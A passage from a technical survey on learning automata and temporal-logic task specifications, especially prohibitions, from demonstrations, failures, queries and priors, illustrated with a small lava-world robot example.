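In *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) instead learn a conjunction of automata, which accepts a trace only if every automaton in it does. For the lava world, one automaton could require the charger, a second could forbid lava and a third could handle drying. Together they would have seven states, compared with four in the single machine, but only five transitions that change the state, compared with six. Lava needs only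 one of these transitions, however many stages the rest of the task has. A designer could also inspect the lava rule on its own, or keep it when the goal changes.

The learner requires every automaton to accept each positive example and at least one to reject each negative example. Solutions can't always be ranked by size, since a pair of automata with three states each and a pair with two and four are each smaller in one automaton and larger in the other. The algorithm therefore starts with one state per automaton, adds states one at a time and returns every solution in which no automaton could have fewer states without another having more. This search is slower than learning a single automaton. With ten examples, two symbols per subtask and a limit of ten minutes, it could handle up to 11 automata.

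Lauffer and colleagues put this learner inside Demonstration Informed Specification Search and repeated the experiment with the two demonstrations. The resulting conjunction matched the task exactly, including the requirement to avoid lava, whereas the earlier single automaton had accepted some forbidden sequences. The search took about as long as before and used fewer than 60 conjectured examples. The demonstrations were the same, so the gain came from a representation that expressed separate rules compactly. The result comes from one small map with known dynamics.

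### Cheaper plans as counterexamples

The planner in these searches has no cost per step, so nothing makes it favour a four-step plan over an eight-step one. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) instead assume that the demonstrator minimises a cost, such as path length, while satisfying an unknown formula. They point out that without this assumption, a formula that is always true would fit the demonstrations.

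Their algorithm proposes a short formula that accepts the demonstrations, then searches for a lower-cost plan that satisfies it. As in their 2018 method, the algorithm assumes that the demonstrator's cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest possible, so a plan must violate the true task if the demonstrator's cost is more than 1 + δ times the plan's. The algorithm adds such plans to its negative examples and proposes another formula, trying longer ones when no short one fits.

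On the small map, "eventually reach the charger" would fail immediately for any δ below 1, because the route through the lava takes half as many steps as the detour. The next formula has to reject e l e c, which it can do by adding "never touch lava". The negative label on e l e c is derived from the assumed limit on the demonstrator's inefficiency, not guessed. Chou and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns a formula under which the demonstrations are optimal, provided the grammar can express one and their other assumptions hold, including that the planner finds a cheaper plan whenever one exists.

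The same reasoning shows when an ordering rule can be learned. In one test, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine and then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From a demonstration on one floor plan, the algorithm learned to visit the mug before the machine and to avoid the obstacles. It did not learn to visit the machine before the goal, because the best route was the same with or without that rule. On a second floor plan, the demonstrator had to double back to the machine before going to the goal. With that demonstration added, the algorithm recovered the whole formula.

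Likewise, if the drying tile lies on the best route from the water to the charger, the sequence w d c is no evidence that drying was necessary.

Chou and colleagues also tested a prohibition that takes effect partway through a task. A robot arm had to fill a cup, grasp it and deliver it, keeping the cup in a safe pose after the grasp. They recorded two human demonstrations in virtual reality and allowed for δ = 0.7. The first two formulas let the arm grasp the cup before filling it, and more efficient plans showed that both were wrong. The third was correct, and it left out a region that both demonstrations had passed through but the task did not require. A state-merging learner can mistake that kind of coincidence for a rule. However, the designers helped by adding "before" and "after" operators to the grammar, and each of the three rounds took 30 minutes.

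### Learning the formula and the behaviour together

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) trains an agent instead of searching for individual better-scoring plans. It starts with a known reward and the game between agents and constraints that Kim and colleagues introduced, but uses temporal-logic formulas as the constraints. A genetic algorithm serves as the agent's opponent, combining and mutating formulas. The agent then trains on the product of the world and an automaton built from the current formula.

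In one navigation task, the agent always had to avoid red regions and had to avoid blue ones until it reached a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the method found a formula with nearly the same structure and distances. The blue rule, like the drying rule, depends on the past, because the same region is forbidden at first and allowed later.

Cho and colleagues then tested the learned constraints in new environments, counting an episode as a violation if it broke the true rule even once. They compared ILCL with methods that learn constraints on individual states and actions, including Anwar and colleagues' method and Kim and colleagues' original game, neither of which can represent history. These methods had violation rates above 85.9 percent in every task. ILCL's rate was lower in every task but still reached 63.3 percent when a gripper had to insert a peg into steeply tilted holes.

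Many of the remaining violations seem to occur because the agent fails to obey the learned formula, rather than because the formula is wrong. Cho and colleagues took example formulas from four tasks and examined only trajectories that fully obeyed them. Those trajectories violated the true rules 7.8 percent of the time on average, ranging from 0 to 18.5 percent. The rate was 11.2 percent in the peg task. The agent's training method treats the constraint as a penalty that reward can offset, and Cho and colleagues say this increases violations in unfamiliar settings.

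### Histories that must lead to different states

A learner can also infer which histories an automaton must distinguish without first identifying what the task forbids. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, compare what an expert does in the same place after different histories. If the expert's action probabilities differ, the two histories must lead to different states of the reward machine.

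Suppose a robot stands on an empty tile between a charger and a drying tile. It turns toward the charger after history e and toward the drying tile after history w. The machine must therefore assign the two histories to different states, which prevents the merge that lost the drying rule earlier. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a "negative example", but neither history is a failure. The pair shows that wetness matters, but not that w c is forbidden. The method infers rewards only after it has found the states.

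The guarantee requires the expert's action probabilities after every possible history up to a certain length. A length of |S|u² is enough for a map with |S| places and a machine with at most u states. For the small map and four states, that is 192 labels, but much shorter histories often suffice. In a task of patrolling four rooms, histories of length six identified the machine, although the bound was 256.

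Estimating those probabilities from recordings takes a lot of data. For a simulated two-jointed arm, Shehab and colleagues collected a million trajectories. At their loosest confidence threshold, they obtained 1,472 pairs, of which 1.9 percent were wrong. Because of those errors, no machine satisfied every pair, so they used a solver that satisfies as many as possible.

Another of their tests shows a weakness that matters more for prohibitions. A robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden arrangement. In the true machine, success leads to one final state and a violation to another. Nothing the robot does in either state changes its reward, so the expert acts at random in both. Its behaviour afterwards is therefore the same whether a history ended in success or in a violation. The algorithm found a three-state machine that fitted the expert's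 behaviour as well as the true four-state machine. When they allowed four states, more than 1,000 machines fitted.

The same problem arises in the lava world, where the robot has nothing left to gain in either *Charged* or *Broken*. The block-stacking learner at least had the expert's action probabilities after a violation. In careful demonstrations in the lava world, the robot never reaches lava, so there is no later behaviour to compare with anything else.

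## What negative examples add

To infer a prohibition from detours, a learner needs a map, a reward and a model of the demonstrator, and the negative examples it generates are conjectures. It doesn't need a map, reward or demonstrator model to use a trace that someone has labelled as a failure. In the smallest useful case, the learner receives the detour e⁷c as a positive trace and the route through the lava, e l e c, as a negative one.

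A one-state automaton no longer fits, because it gives every trace the same verdict. Two states are enough, but there are very different ways to use them:

- The *lava sink* accepts until the robot touches lava, then rejects forever.
- The *lava toggle* switches between accepting and rejecting at every lava tile, so a second visit to lava cancels the first.
- The *odd count* ignores lava. It accepts if the robot has crossed an odd number of empty tiles. The detour has seven and the short route has two.

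| Trace | True task | Lava sink | Lava toggle | Odd count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e⁷c | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| e l e c | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| e l l c | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| e⁸c | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| e | reject | accept | accept | accept |

Only the lava sink automaton forbids lava, but it does not require the robot to charge. It accepts the empty trace ε, in which the robot has not moved, so an agent rewarded for acceptance could earn its reward by standing still.

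Many other automata fit equally well. With five labels there are 4,096 two-state automata, since each of the ten transitions has two possible destinations and there are four choices of accepting states. Of these, 128 fit both traces. Only four of the 128 reject every trace that contains lava, and three of those four also forbid water, drying tiles or both. None of the 128 requires the robot to charge.

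The negative trace shows that something went wrong on the short route, but not what. The short route differs from the detour in its lava, its length and its number of empty tiles, and a learner that only counts states has no basis for singling out the lava.

### Violations and unfinished traces

Suppose someone also labels three unfinished traces as negative: ε, e l (the robot is standing in the lava) and e⁷ (it is next to the charger). No two-state automaton fits all five traces. A three-state automaton does, with e looping on *Working*, c leading to *Done* and l leading to *Broken*. This automaton is correct apart from the drying rule. But the traces also fit a three-state automaton in which a second lava tile leads from *Broken* back to *Working*.

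The trace e⁷ restores the goal condition, because the robot has done everything except charge, but it provides no information about lava. The trace e l provides little, since it would be a failure even if lava were harmless. In e l e c the robot charges and still fails, so a missing charge can't explain the failure. A recording that stops at the moment of the violation therefore loses most of its value, unless its label distinguishes a violation from an unfinished attempt.

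*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) makes that distinction with three kinds of trace. A goal trace must end in the accepting state, a dead-end trace in the rejecting state, and an incomplete trace in neither. No transition leaves the accepting or rejecting state.

In this format, the original two traces are much more informative. Suppose e⁷c is a goal trace, e l e c is a dead end, and the automaton has one state besides the two final ones. The label e must loop, because otherwise the first step would give both traces the same verdict, so c must lead to acceptance. If l also looped, the trace through lava would end in acceptance, so l must lead to rejection. Only the transitions on w and d remain undetermined. The gain comes from the designer's assumption that violations are permanent, which neither trace demonstrates.

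### The cost of finding the smallest automaton

Gold and Angluin both showed in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a set of labelled traces is NP-hard. The corresponding yes-or-no question, whether any automaton with at most m states fits the traces, is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P = NP.

*Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) retells a short proof by Zhang that shows the source of the difficulty. The proof starts from graph colouring, where the points of a network must be coloured so that no two linked points share a colour. Each point becomes a label, and a trace consisting of that label alone is negative. Each link between points u and v becomes another label, f, with the trace u f positive and v f negative. Since f has different outcomes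 after u and after v, u and v must lead to different states. The states therefore correspond to colours, and K colours suffice exactly when an automaton with K + 1 states fits the traces. For a task learner, the equivalent difficulty is deciding which histories can share a state.

Dumitru and colleagues prove that the problem stays NP-complete even when the data consist of every beginning of a single string over two labels, which corresponds to one long recording with a verdict after every step. Finding an approximately smallest automaton is also hard in the worst case. Pitt and Warmuth, in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (1993), proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the number of states within any fixed power of the minimum.

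The problem can be solved in polynomial time if every string up to a given length is classified as accepted or rejected. Pitt and Warmuth cite an algorithm by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin that does this. With an alphabet of five labels, there are 488,281 strings of length eight or less to classify. Angluin showed that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fraction of the classifications is missing.

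### What a sufficient sample contains

Practical learners often return an automaton that is small but not the smallest. RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), an algorithm by Oncina and García, extends the state merging described earlier by checking each merge against the labelled traces. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) explains that RPNI colours settled states red and their successors blue. It merges a blue state with a red one if the result still fits every labelled trace, and colours the blue state red if no such merge is possible. RPNI runs in polynomial time, but *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) notes that the resulting automaton may not be minimal.

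In the version of RPNI in *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025), the initial tree contains only the positive traces. From e⁷c, RPNI first merges the seven empty tiles into a loop, then tries to merge the accepting state into the same loop. The negative trace e l e c does not prevent this, because the automaton has no transition for lava (l) and so already rejects the trace. The result is a single accepting state with loops on e and c, which no longer requires the goal and still has no lava transition. Adding e⁷ as a negative example blocks the last merge and restores the goal requirement, but the automaton still has no lava transition.

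*Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016) describes a tree that also includes the negative traces, so some of its states are rejecting and others have no label. With these traces, the lava edge exists from the start. RPNI cannot merge the state after lava with the initial state, because e l e c and e⁷c would then end in the same state. The same two traces now produce the lava sink.

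Either version needs the right examples. A characteristic sample is a set of labelled traces from which a given algorithm always produces a correct result, even if the input also includes other correctly labelled traces. *Constructing Concise Characteristic Samples for Acceptors of Omega Regular Languages* (2022) credits Gold with showing that deterministic finite automata have such samples of polynomial size. It also notes that a learner may be wrong on arbitrarily large samples that do not contain one. For example, a thousand more recordings of e l e c would not rule out the lava toggle.

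For the lava rule, we can work out what the sample has to show. Suppose other traces have already separated *Dry*, *Wet* and *Charged*. The ending d c, in which the robot dries off and then charges, completes the task from both *Dry* and *Wet*. If it fails after lava, lava must have led somewhere else. The following negative traces are enough:

- l d c shows that lava breaks the task for a dry robot.
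- w l d c shows the same for a wet one.
- l e d c, l w d c, l d d c and l l d c show that no later tile repairs the damage.
- l c shows that charging does not repair it either.

The learner therefore needs seven failures to learn a rule that can be stated in a few words. For a task with ten unfinished states, it would need a lava failure from each one, unless it kept the lava rule in a separate automaton, as Lauffer and colleagues' method can.

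### Failures from the agent's own exploration

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues let a reinforcement learner collect the traces. The agent starts with an automaton that neither accepts nor rejects anything. Whenever an episode contradicts the current automaton, the algorithm adds that episode's trace to a list of counterexamples and searches for an automaton that fits the whole list. It adds a state only when no automaton of the current size fits, so the result has as few states as possible.

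They tested this on 50 randomly generated layouts per task in Toro Icarte and colleagues' office environment, where breaking a decoration ends the episode. The table gives the average number of counterexamples used to learn the final automaton and the total time spent learning automata.

| Task | Goal traces | Dead ends | Incomplete traces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 s |
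| Deliver coffee and mail | 3.9 | 9.3 | 15.8 | 18.9 s |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | 1.6 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 163.2 s |

The rule about decorations is the same in all three tasks, yet the number of dead ends rises fivefold. This is probably partly because the coffee task has two unfinished states and the visiting task has four, and each needs its own transition to rejection. The figures count only the broken decorations that led to a correction of the automaton, not every one the agent broke.

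The amount of computation rose too. In a crafting game without dead ends, the hardest task needed an eight-state automaton and about 117 counterexamples. On that task, 9 of the 20 runs exceeded a two-hour limit on a single search.

A learned prohibition can have gaps even when the data includes dead ends. In the smallest automaton for the coffee task, an agent without coffee that steps on a decoration moves to the rejecting state only if there is no coffee on the same tile. This exception is harmless in these layouts because decorations never share a tile with anything else. A learned goal can also be incomplete. In one layout, the agent could not reach the office without first passing the coffee, so a learner using only that layout would learn that reaching the office was enough. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use many layouts partly to avoid this.

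Exploring in a simulator avoids the danger of real failures, but the simulator's designer must include the hazard and a signal that marks it as a failure. In the lava world, where lava does not stop the robot, an agent exploring without a lava detector would record e l e c as a goal trace and learn that the shortcut is acceptable.

### Failed demonstrations and computed counterexamples

A demonstrator could provide negative examples by failing on purpose. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) describe an earlier inverse reinforcement learning method that seeks behaviour close to successful demonstrations and far from failed ones. They object that it needs many failures, which can be very costly. They instead compute the failures with a model checker, a program that tests a system against a formal rule.

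In one example, an agent on an eight-by-eight grid moves at random 20 percent of the time. The expert's policy has a 24.6 percent chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but the 10,000 demonstrations contain only safe runs. The reward that a standard learner fitted to them identified the goal but did not distinguish unsafe cells from their neighbours. The resulting policy had an 82.6 percent chance of entering an unsafe cell.

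Zhou and Li's algorithm starts from a policy already known to be safe, such as staying in the first cell, and then repeats a loop:

1. It chooses a reward and computes the best policy for it.
2. The model checker calculates the probability that this policy enters an unsafe cell.
3. If the probability is within the limit, the policy joins a list of safe candidates. If not, the checker returns a set of unsafe paths whose combined probability exceeds the limit.
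4. The algorithm chooses a new reward that favours the expert over the candidates, and the candidates over the unsafe paths. After a failed check, it gives more weight to avoiding the unsafe paths.

The final policy's risk was 19.0 percent with a limit of 20 percent, and 4.2 percent with a limit of 5 percent. The algorithm always returns a policy whose risk in the model is within the limit. However, Zhou and Li built the model from sampled data in two of their three case studies, so the guarantee in those two depends on how accurate the model is.

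Stricter risk limits also reduce performance. When balancing a pole on a moving cart, the standard learner kept the pole up for 165 steps on average, with a 49.1 percent risk of a violation. A risk limit of 10 percent gave 136 steps and a risk of 7.2 percent, while a limit of 5 percent gave 83 steps and a risk of 0.04 percent. The safest possible policy let the pole fall after 8 steps. In another task, a car had to climb out of a valley while obeying speed limits near the edges. With a risk limit of 20 percent, it never reached the top in the time allowed.

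The model checker can produce as many of these counterexamples as the learner needs without hurting anyone. But it can recognise an unsafe path only because Zhou and Li wrote a formula that identifies the unsafe states. The method therefore does not discover new prohibitions, and a designer with such a formula could also build the rule directly into the automaton.

### Questions to a person

A person can label a trace that no robot has carried out. Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987) uses two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a particular trace completes the task. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, requests a trace that the automaton misclassifies.

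L\* systematically tests hazards that have a label. For every state it has found, it tries every label in the alphabet, followed by a set of endings that help to tell states apart. Once it has found *Wet*, it therefore tests what happens if a wet robot touches lava, and it can generate traces like w l d c without anyone planning them.

A yes-or-no answer about whether a trace is valid still does not distinguish violations from unfinished traces. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* uses prefix queries, in which the learner asks whether a trace could still be the beginning of a valid one. The answer is yes for e⁷ and no for e l, so a single query identifies a broken prohibition without needing the ending d c.

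Comparisons can make the same distinction. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents REMAP, a version of L\* that learns from answers about which of two traces is better, or whether they are equally good. Ranking e⁷c above e⁷, and e⁷ above e l e c, separates success, incompleteness and violation. But if the person answering considers every failure equally bad, their answers convey no more than yes-or-no labels would.

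REMAP represents the unknown value of each trace as a variable in its table. It merges the variables of two traces when the teacher judges them equal, and records an inequality when the teacher judges one better. A constraint solver then finds values that satisfy all the answers. If the resulting automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample and its correct value.

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP needs at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries when a smallest correct automaton has n states and k possible output values. The number of comparisons grows polynomially with n and with the length of the longest counterexample. In tests on 14 office and crafting tasks, it closely followed 0.2114 N ln N, where N is the number of different traces in the table. With 1,000 traces, that is about 1,460 comparisons, while a version of L\* would need 1,000 membership queries. The teacher in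 these tests was a program that knew the correct answer and never contradicted itself, whereas a person would probably tire long before answering 1,000 questions.

Equivalence queries are harder still for people, because nobody can check an automaton against infinitely many traces by inspection. Hsiung and colleagues offer a version that checks a sample of traces instead. To limit the error rate to 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the first check needs 369 samples, and later checks need more. The error rate is measured over the sampling distribution, so if only one sampled trace in 200 contains lava, an automaton that ignores lava but is otherwise correct has an error rate of at most 0.5 percent and satisfies the guarantee. This problem did not arise in the experiments, which drew labels uniformly, but samples from careful everyday operation would contain very few hazards.

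### Questions to a language model

A language model can answer more questions than a person is willing to. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give a model a written description of the task and ask it membership queries. A solver finds two of the smallest automata that fit the labels so far, and the learner asks about a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. The program restricts the model's final answer to "yes", "no" or "unsure". The learner repeats this process in each round of Demonstration Informed Specification Search, adding the model's labels to those conjectured from the two lava-world demonstrations.

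Letting the model answer "unsure" improved the results. Without that option, the model often wrote that it was unsure and then invented an answer, which added features to the automaton that neither the description nor the demonstrations supported. The effect was greatest when L\* chose the questions, because it asked about many transitions that made little difference to the task. L\*'s thoroughness about hazards is therefore a drawback when the answers are unreliable. L\* also could not handle uncertainty, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues converted "unsure" answers to "no", which made them negative examples.

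When the search asked the language model no questions, it did not find an automaton that scored as well as the true one in the rounds available. Asking up to 32 questions per round generally improved the scores, and many runs recovered the exact automaton. Even when the description contained every rule, the search needed the demonstrations and 5 to 15 rounds to find a good automaton. In the transcript printed in the paper, the model checks only one rule before each answer, which is enough to justify a "no", but a "yes" requires checking all three. The model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which is far weaker than current models, so its errors are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail.

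In some runs the researchers removed the drying rule from the description, and the demonstrations helped to recover it. They never removed the lava rule, "lava must be avoided at all costs", so the experiment doesn't show whether demonstrations could help to recover that rule too. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest that a model might use common knowledge, such as the danger of lava, to fill in rules that the description omits. They add that this could backfire when the real rules are nuanced or counter-intuitive. Common knowledge may also be no help with an unmarked floor that only one factory's staff know to avoid.

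### Wrong labels and missing questions

Most of these learners fit every label exactly, so a single wrong label can cause lasting errors in the learned automaton. In *L\*LM*, the program stores each answer and never repeats a question, which prevents contradictions but also preserves mistakes.

The effect of a wrong label depends on whether it is negative or positive. If someone wrongly labels d c as negative, the automaton may forbid a dry robot from using a drying tile, so the robot takes longer routes or gets stuck. If someone wrongly labels e l e c as positive, every automaton that fits the labels must allow lava at least in that trace. Correct negatives such as l d c do not cancel the mistake, because an exact learner has to fit both labels, for instance by allowing lava after an empty tile but not at the very start. An optimising agent would then have a reason to use this exception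 whenever it shortened the route.

Asking about a dangerous trace is safe because nobody has to carry it out, so questions can cover hazards that are too dangerous to sample, provided the alphabet can represent them. If one of the empty tiles on the detour has fresh paint that the robot must not touch, but the sensors record the tile as e, L\* can try every label in every state and none of its questions will be about paint.

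## Preferring restrictive automata and cautious plans

A learner without failed demonstrations, a map or anyone to question must still choose among the automata that accept e⁷c. State merging favours small automata, which tend to permit too much. A learner can instead favour automata that forbid as much as possible, since later successful demonstrations can correct an automaton that is too strict but not one that is too permissive. A cautious planner can similarly choose routes that stay acceptable even if some unfamiliar event turns out to be forbidden.

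### The smallest language that fits

Avellaneda and Petrenko (2018), in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples*, turned this preference into a precise problem. The learner receives a finite set P of positive traces and a limit n on the number of states. A candidate is any automaton with at most n states that accepts every trace in P. The learner must find a candidate A such that no other candidate's language lies strictly inside A's:

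there is no A′ with |A′| ≤ n, P ⊆ L(A′) and L(A′) ⊊ L(A).

The preference for small languages rules out the trivial automaton, and a low enough limit rules out the one that accepts exactly the recorded traces.

As with any finite class of languages, the target is identifiable in the limit, because it is the smallest language left once the demonstrations have ruled out every language that omits a correct trace. This works only if n is large enough for the true automaton and if the demonstrators eventually show everything the task permits, including unnecessary visits to the drying tile.

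Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, solve the problem with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. One set of variables records which state each label leads to, and another records which states are accepting. The search has four steps:

1. It takes the one-state automaton that accepts everything as the current automaton A.
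2. It writes a formula describing an automaton A′ with at most n states that accepts every trace in P, accepts nothing that A rejects, and rejects something that A accepts.
3. If the solver finds suitable values, they define A′. The search makes A′ the current automaton and returns to step 2.
4. If no suitable values exist, it returns A.

The formula tracks every pair of states that the two automata can reach on the same trace and rules out any pair in which A rejects and A′ accepts, so A′ accepts no trace that A rejects. It also requires a trace of at most n² labels that A accepts and A′ rejects, so the language of A′ is strictly smaller. The search must end because there are finitely many automata of this size and each new one has a smaller language than the last.

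Avellaneda and Petrenko's algorithm instead generates and accumulates its own negative examples. Roy and colleagues compared the two methods on 28 random automata with 2 to 10 states, using 1,000 positive traces from each. On average, Roy and colleagues' method needed 14 percent as many iterations but took 1.09 times as long.

They also adapted the idea to temporal-logic formulas, where a partly symbolic version ran 173.9 percent faster than one guided only by counterexamples. The test used 12 common patterns, including rules that some event must never happen, with 10,000 positive traces for each. The faster method's formula was at least as strict as the true one in only five of the 12 cases. In the other seven, it accepted something that the true formula forbade, despite the preference for strictness, possibly because the method compared formulas only on traces of up to eight labels and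 so could not guarantee a minimal answer.

### How the state limit changes the answer

Several automata can be minimal, because two languages may overlap without either containing the other. For example, if e⁷c is the only demonstration and two states are allowed, one minimal automaton accepts any sequence of e and c, so it forbids lava but does not require the robot to charge. Another accepts every episode that ends at the charger, whether or not the robot crosses lava. The definition does not rank one above the other, so the solver may return the second.

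Bordais and Neider's learner breaks such ties by choosing an automaton that accepts the fewest traces of at most 2n − 2 labels. This automaton also has a minimal language. If another candidate had a strictly smaller language, the two automata would disagree on a trace of at most 2n − 2 labels, because any two n-state automata with different languages do. The other candidate would reject that trace and accept no trace that the chosen automaton rejects. It would therefore accept fewer traces within the length limit, and the learner would not have chosen the first automaton.

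For the two-state automata above, the count covers traces of up to two labels. The automaton that forbids lava accepts seven of these and the one that permits lava accepts five, so the counting criterion selects the one that permits lava. The table shows what it selects from e⁷c as the limit rises.

| States allowed | What the selected automaton accepts | Lava route e l e c | Shorter detour e⁶c | Drying off, w d c |
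|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | accept | accept | accept |
| 2 | Any episode that ends at the charger | accept | accept | accept |
| 3 | Any number of empty tiles, then the charger | reject | accept | reject |
| 4 | An odd number of empty tiles, then the charger | reject | reject | reject |
| 10 | Only e⁷c | reject | reject | reject |

With a third state, the learner can add a sink, and every label that the demonstrator did not use leads there. These labels include lava, but also water and drying tiles. With a fourth state, the automaton can also require an odd number of empty tiles, because the demonstration crossed seven, so it rejects a safe detour across six. The true automaton also has four states, but no limit on the number of states recovers it from this demonstration, because a stricter automaton always fits. To recover it, the learner would need demonstrations that use the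 harmless labels and vary the number of empty tiles.

Finding the lowest count is hard. Bordais and Neider prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some automaton with at most n states accepts all the demonstrations and no more than k traces up to the chosen length. But a binary search over k needs few calls to a solver. With four states and five labels, there are 19,531 traces of up to six labels, so 15 calls are enough. For Roy and colleagues' method, the best known bound on the number of calls grows exponentially with n. In experiments, however, the counting algorithm was slower than Roy and colleagues' method. Bordais and Neider had more success with an approximate version that gives the older method a better starting point.

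A small language may also reflect the physics of the demonstrations rather than a rule. From recordings of a simulated drone, Roy and colleagues learned that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. This is a useful description of how the drone flew, but an agent that treated it as a rule would avoid changing yaw without changing roll.

### A readable rule from safe examples

A learner can limit this excess by forbidding only the unfamiliar places that an agent would otherwise visit. *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) does this in three stages, starting with demonstrations that it treats as entirely positive.

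The method first trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each demonstrated state and reconstructs it. The network reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. The method then trains an agent on the task reward with no constraints. The states that this agent visits but the autoencoder reconstructs badly become the negative examples. Finally, another network learns a logical rule that separates the negative examples from the demonstrated states. Like the methods that learn from detours, this one needs a model of the environment and its reward, but its output is a formula that a person can read.

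In a test on a two-dimensional navigation task, the method's rule for the forbidden region was x < 10.9 and y > 7.6, which had an overlap of 0.86 with the true region, where 1 is a perfect match. When 10, 20 and 30 percent of the demonstrations ignored the constraint, the overlap fell to 0.81, 0.67 and 0.40. Baert and colleagues consider the method effective with up to 20 percent violations, though at that level the rule's lower bound on y had already dropped from 7.6 to 4.4.

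On the small map, the unconstrained agent would take the short route, so the three tiles on that route that the demonstrations never visited would become negative examples. A rule about coordinates could then forbid the whole middle of the bottom row. The method would not forbid water or drying tiles elsewhere unless the unconstrained agent had a reason to go there. But like the earlier methods that learn forbidden states, it would miss hazards away from that agent's route and could not represent the drying rule.

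### The size principle

A learner can use probability to prefer strict rules less strongly than by always choosing the smallest language. If the demonstrator picks each demonstration uniformly at random from the M traces that the task accepts, each demonstration has probability 1/M. A rule that halves the number of accepted traces therefore doubles the probability of every demonstration that obeys it. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum called this effect the size principle.

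The table covers traces of eight labels in which the robot first charges at the end. For each of several sets of rules, it gives the factor by which one demonstration of the detour e⁷c raises the odds of those rules relative to having no prohibitions.

| Prohibitions | Accepted traces | Factor per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4⁷ = 16,384 | 1 |
| Charging while wet | 8,256 | 2.0 |
| Lava | 3⁷ = 2,187 | 7.5 |
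| Lava; charging while wet (the true task) | 1,094 | 15 |
| Lava; water | 2⁷ = 128 | 128 |
| Lava; water; drying tiles | 1 | 16,384 |

Three detours raise the odds of a lava rule by a factor of about 420, even though the learner has no map, no reward and no examples of failure. But the same detours favour a blanket ban on lava, water and drying tiles over the true task by a factor of 1,094³, or about 1.3 billion. The learner would still prefer the true task only if its prior favoured that task by more than this factor.

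The calculation is correct, but it wrongly assumes that the demonstrator draws at random from the 1,094 correct traces. Under that assumption, e⁷c would be a rare choice, and seeing it three times in a row would be excellent evidence for a blanket ban. A real demonstrator repeats it because it is the best safe route on that map. The random-action posterior avoids part of this problem because it covers only what a robot could do on the map. On a map without water, a ban on water excludes nothing, so demonstrations there don't support it.

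More varied demonstrations correct the error quickly. If the robot gets wet, dries off, crosses five empty tiles and charges, the blanket ban and the ban on lava and water both give that trace a probability of zero. The true task then has the highest likelihood of the six sets of rules in the table. The size principle therefore works best when demonstrators show the full range of acceptable behaviour, which careful and efficient demonstrators have little reason to do.

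### A prior over things to avoid

The learner can also start with a conservative prior, a preference for hypotheses that forbid more. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) builds one into a learner of temporal-logic formulas. Each formula combines conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the robot must complete, and orders in which it must complete them. The designer lists candidate threats, such as places the robot may need to avoid. Before seeing any demonstrations, the learner gives each threat an independent 80 percent chance of being forbidden.

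The learner then applies a rough version of the size principle. A formula with N clauses has 2^N combinations of true and false clauses, and only one satisfies the formula. Shah and colleagues treat the combinations as equally probable, so each extra clause doubles the likelihood the formula assigns to a demonstration that satisfies it. They set the penalty for violations so that one demonstration that violates the formula cancels four that satisfy it.

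The odds that a threat is prohibited start at 4 to 1 and double with each demonstration that avoids it. After three such demonstrations they are 32 to 1, a probability of about 97 percent. If the designer of the lava robot listed lava, water and drying tiles as candidates, all three would reach 97 percent. The likelihood doesn't depend on whether a threat was in the robot's way, so a carpet in a distant corner would also reach 97 percent.

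In a simulated test, an agent visited several points while avoiding five threats, whose positions changed at random between demonstrations. An alternative likelihood that did not reward extra clauses favoured simple, uninformative formulas, while the likelihood based on the size principle recovered more of the true specification. When only some of the points had to be visited in a set order, the true formula was among the five most probable after ten or more demonstrations.

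The second test used 71 recordings of people setting a table without letting their wrists get too close to a centrepiece. With a suitable prior over orderings, the true formula was among the top five for every sample size tested. A prior that favoured longer sequences led the learner to add a rule that the fork must be placed before the spoon. All but four of the demonstrations happened to follow that order.

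Shah and colleagues report more than 90 percent similarity between the learned and true specifications in both tests, but this measure is a weak test of whether prohibitions were learned. It divides the number of clauses that two formulas share by the number that appear in either. The full table task has eight placements, three ordering relations and one prohibition, so a formula that omitted only the prohibition would still score 11/12, or about 92 percent. The centrepiece was the only candidate threat and was in fact forbidden, so the task could not show whether the method tends to ban harmless things.

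An extended version, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), also learns from negative examples. A formula with N clauses can fail in 2^N − 1 ways, so a negative example is strong evidence against formulas that accept it but barely distinguishes between long formulas that reject it.

### Planning for several possible tasks

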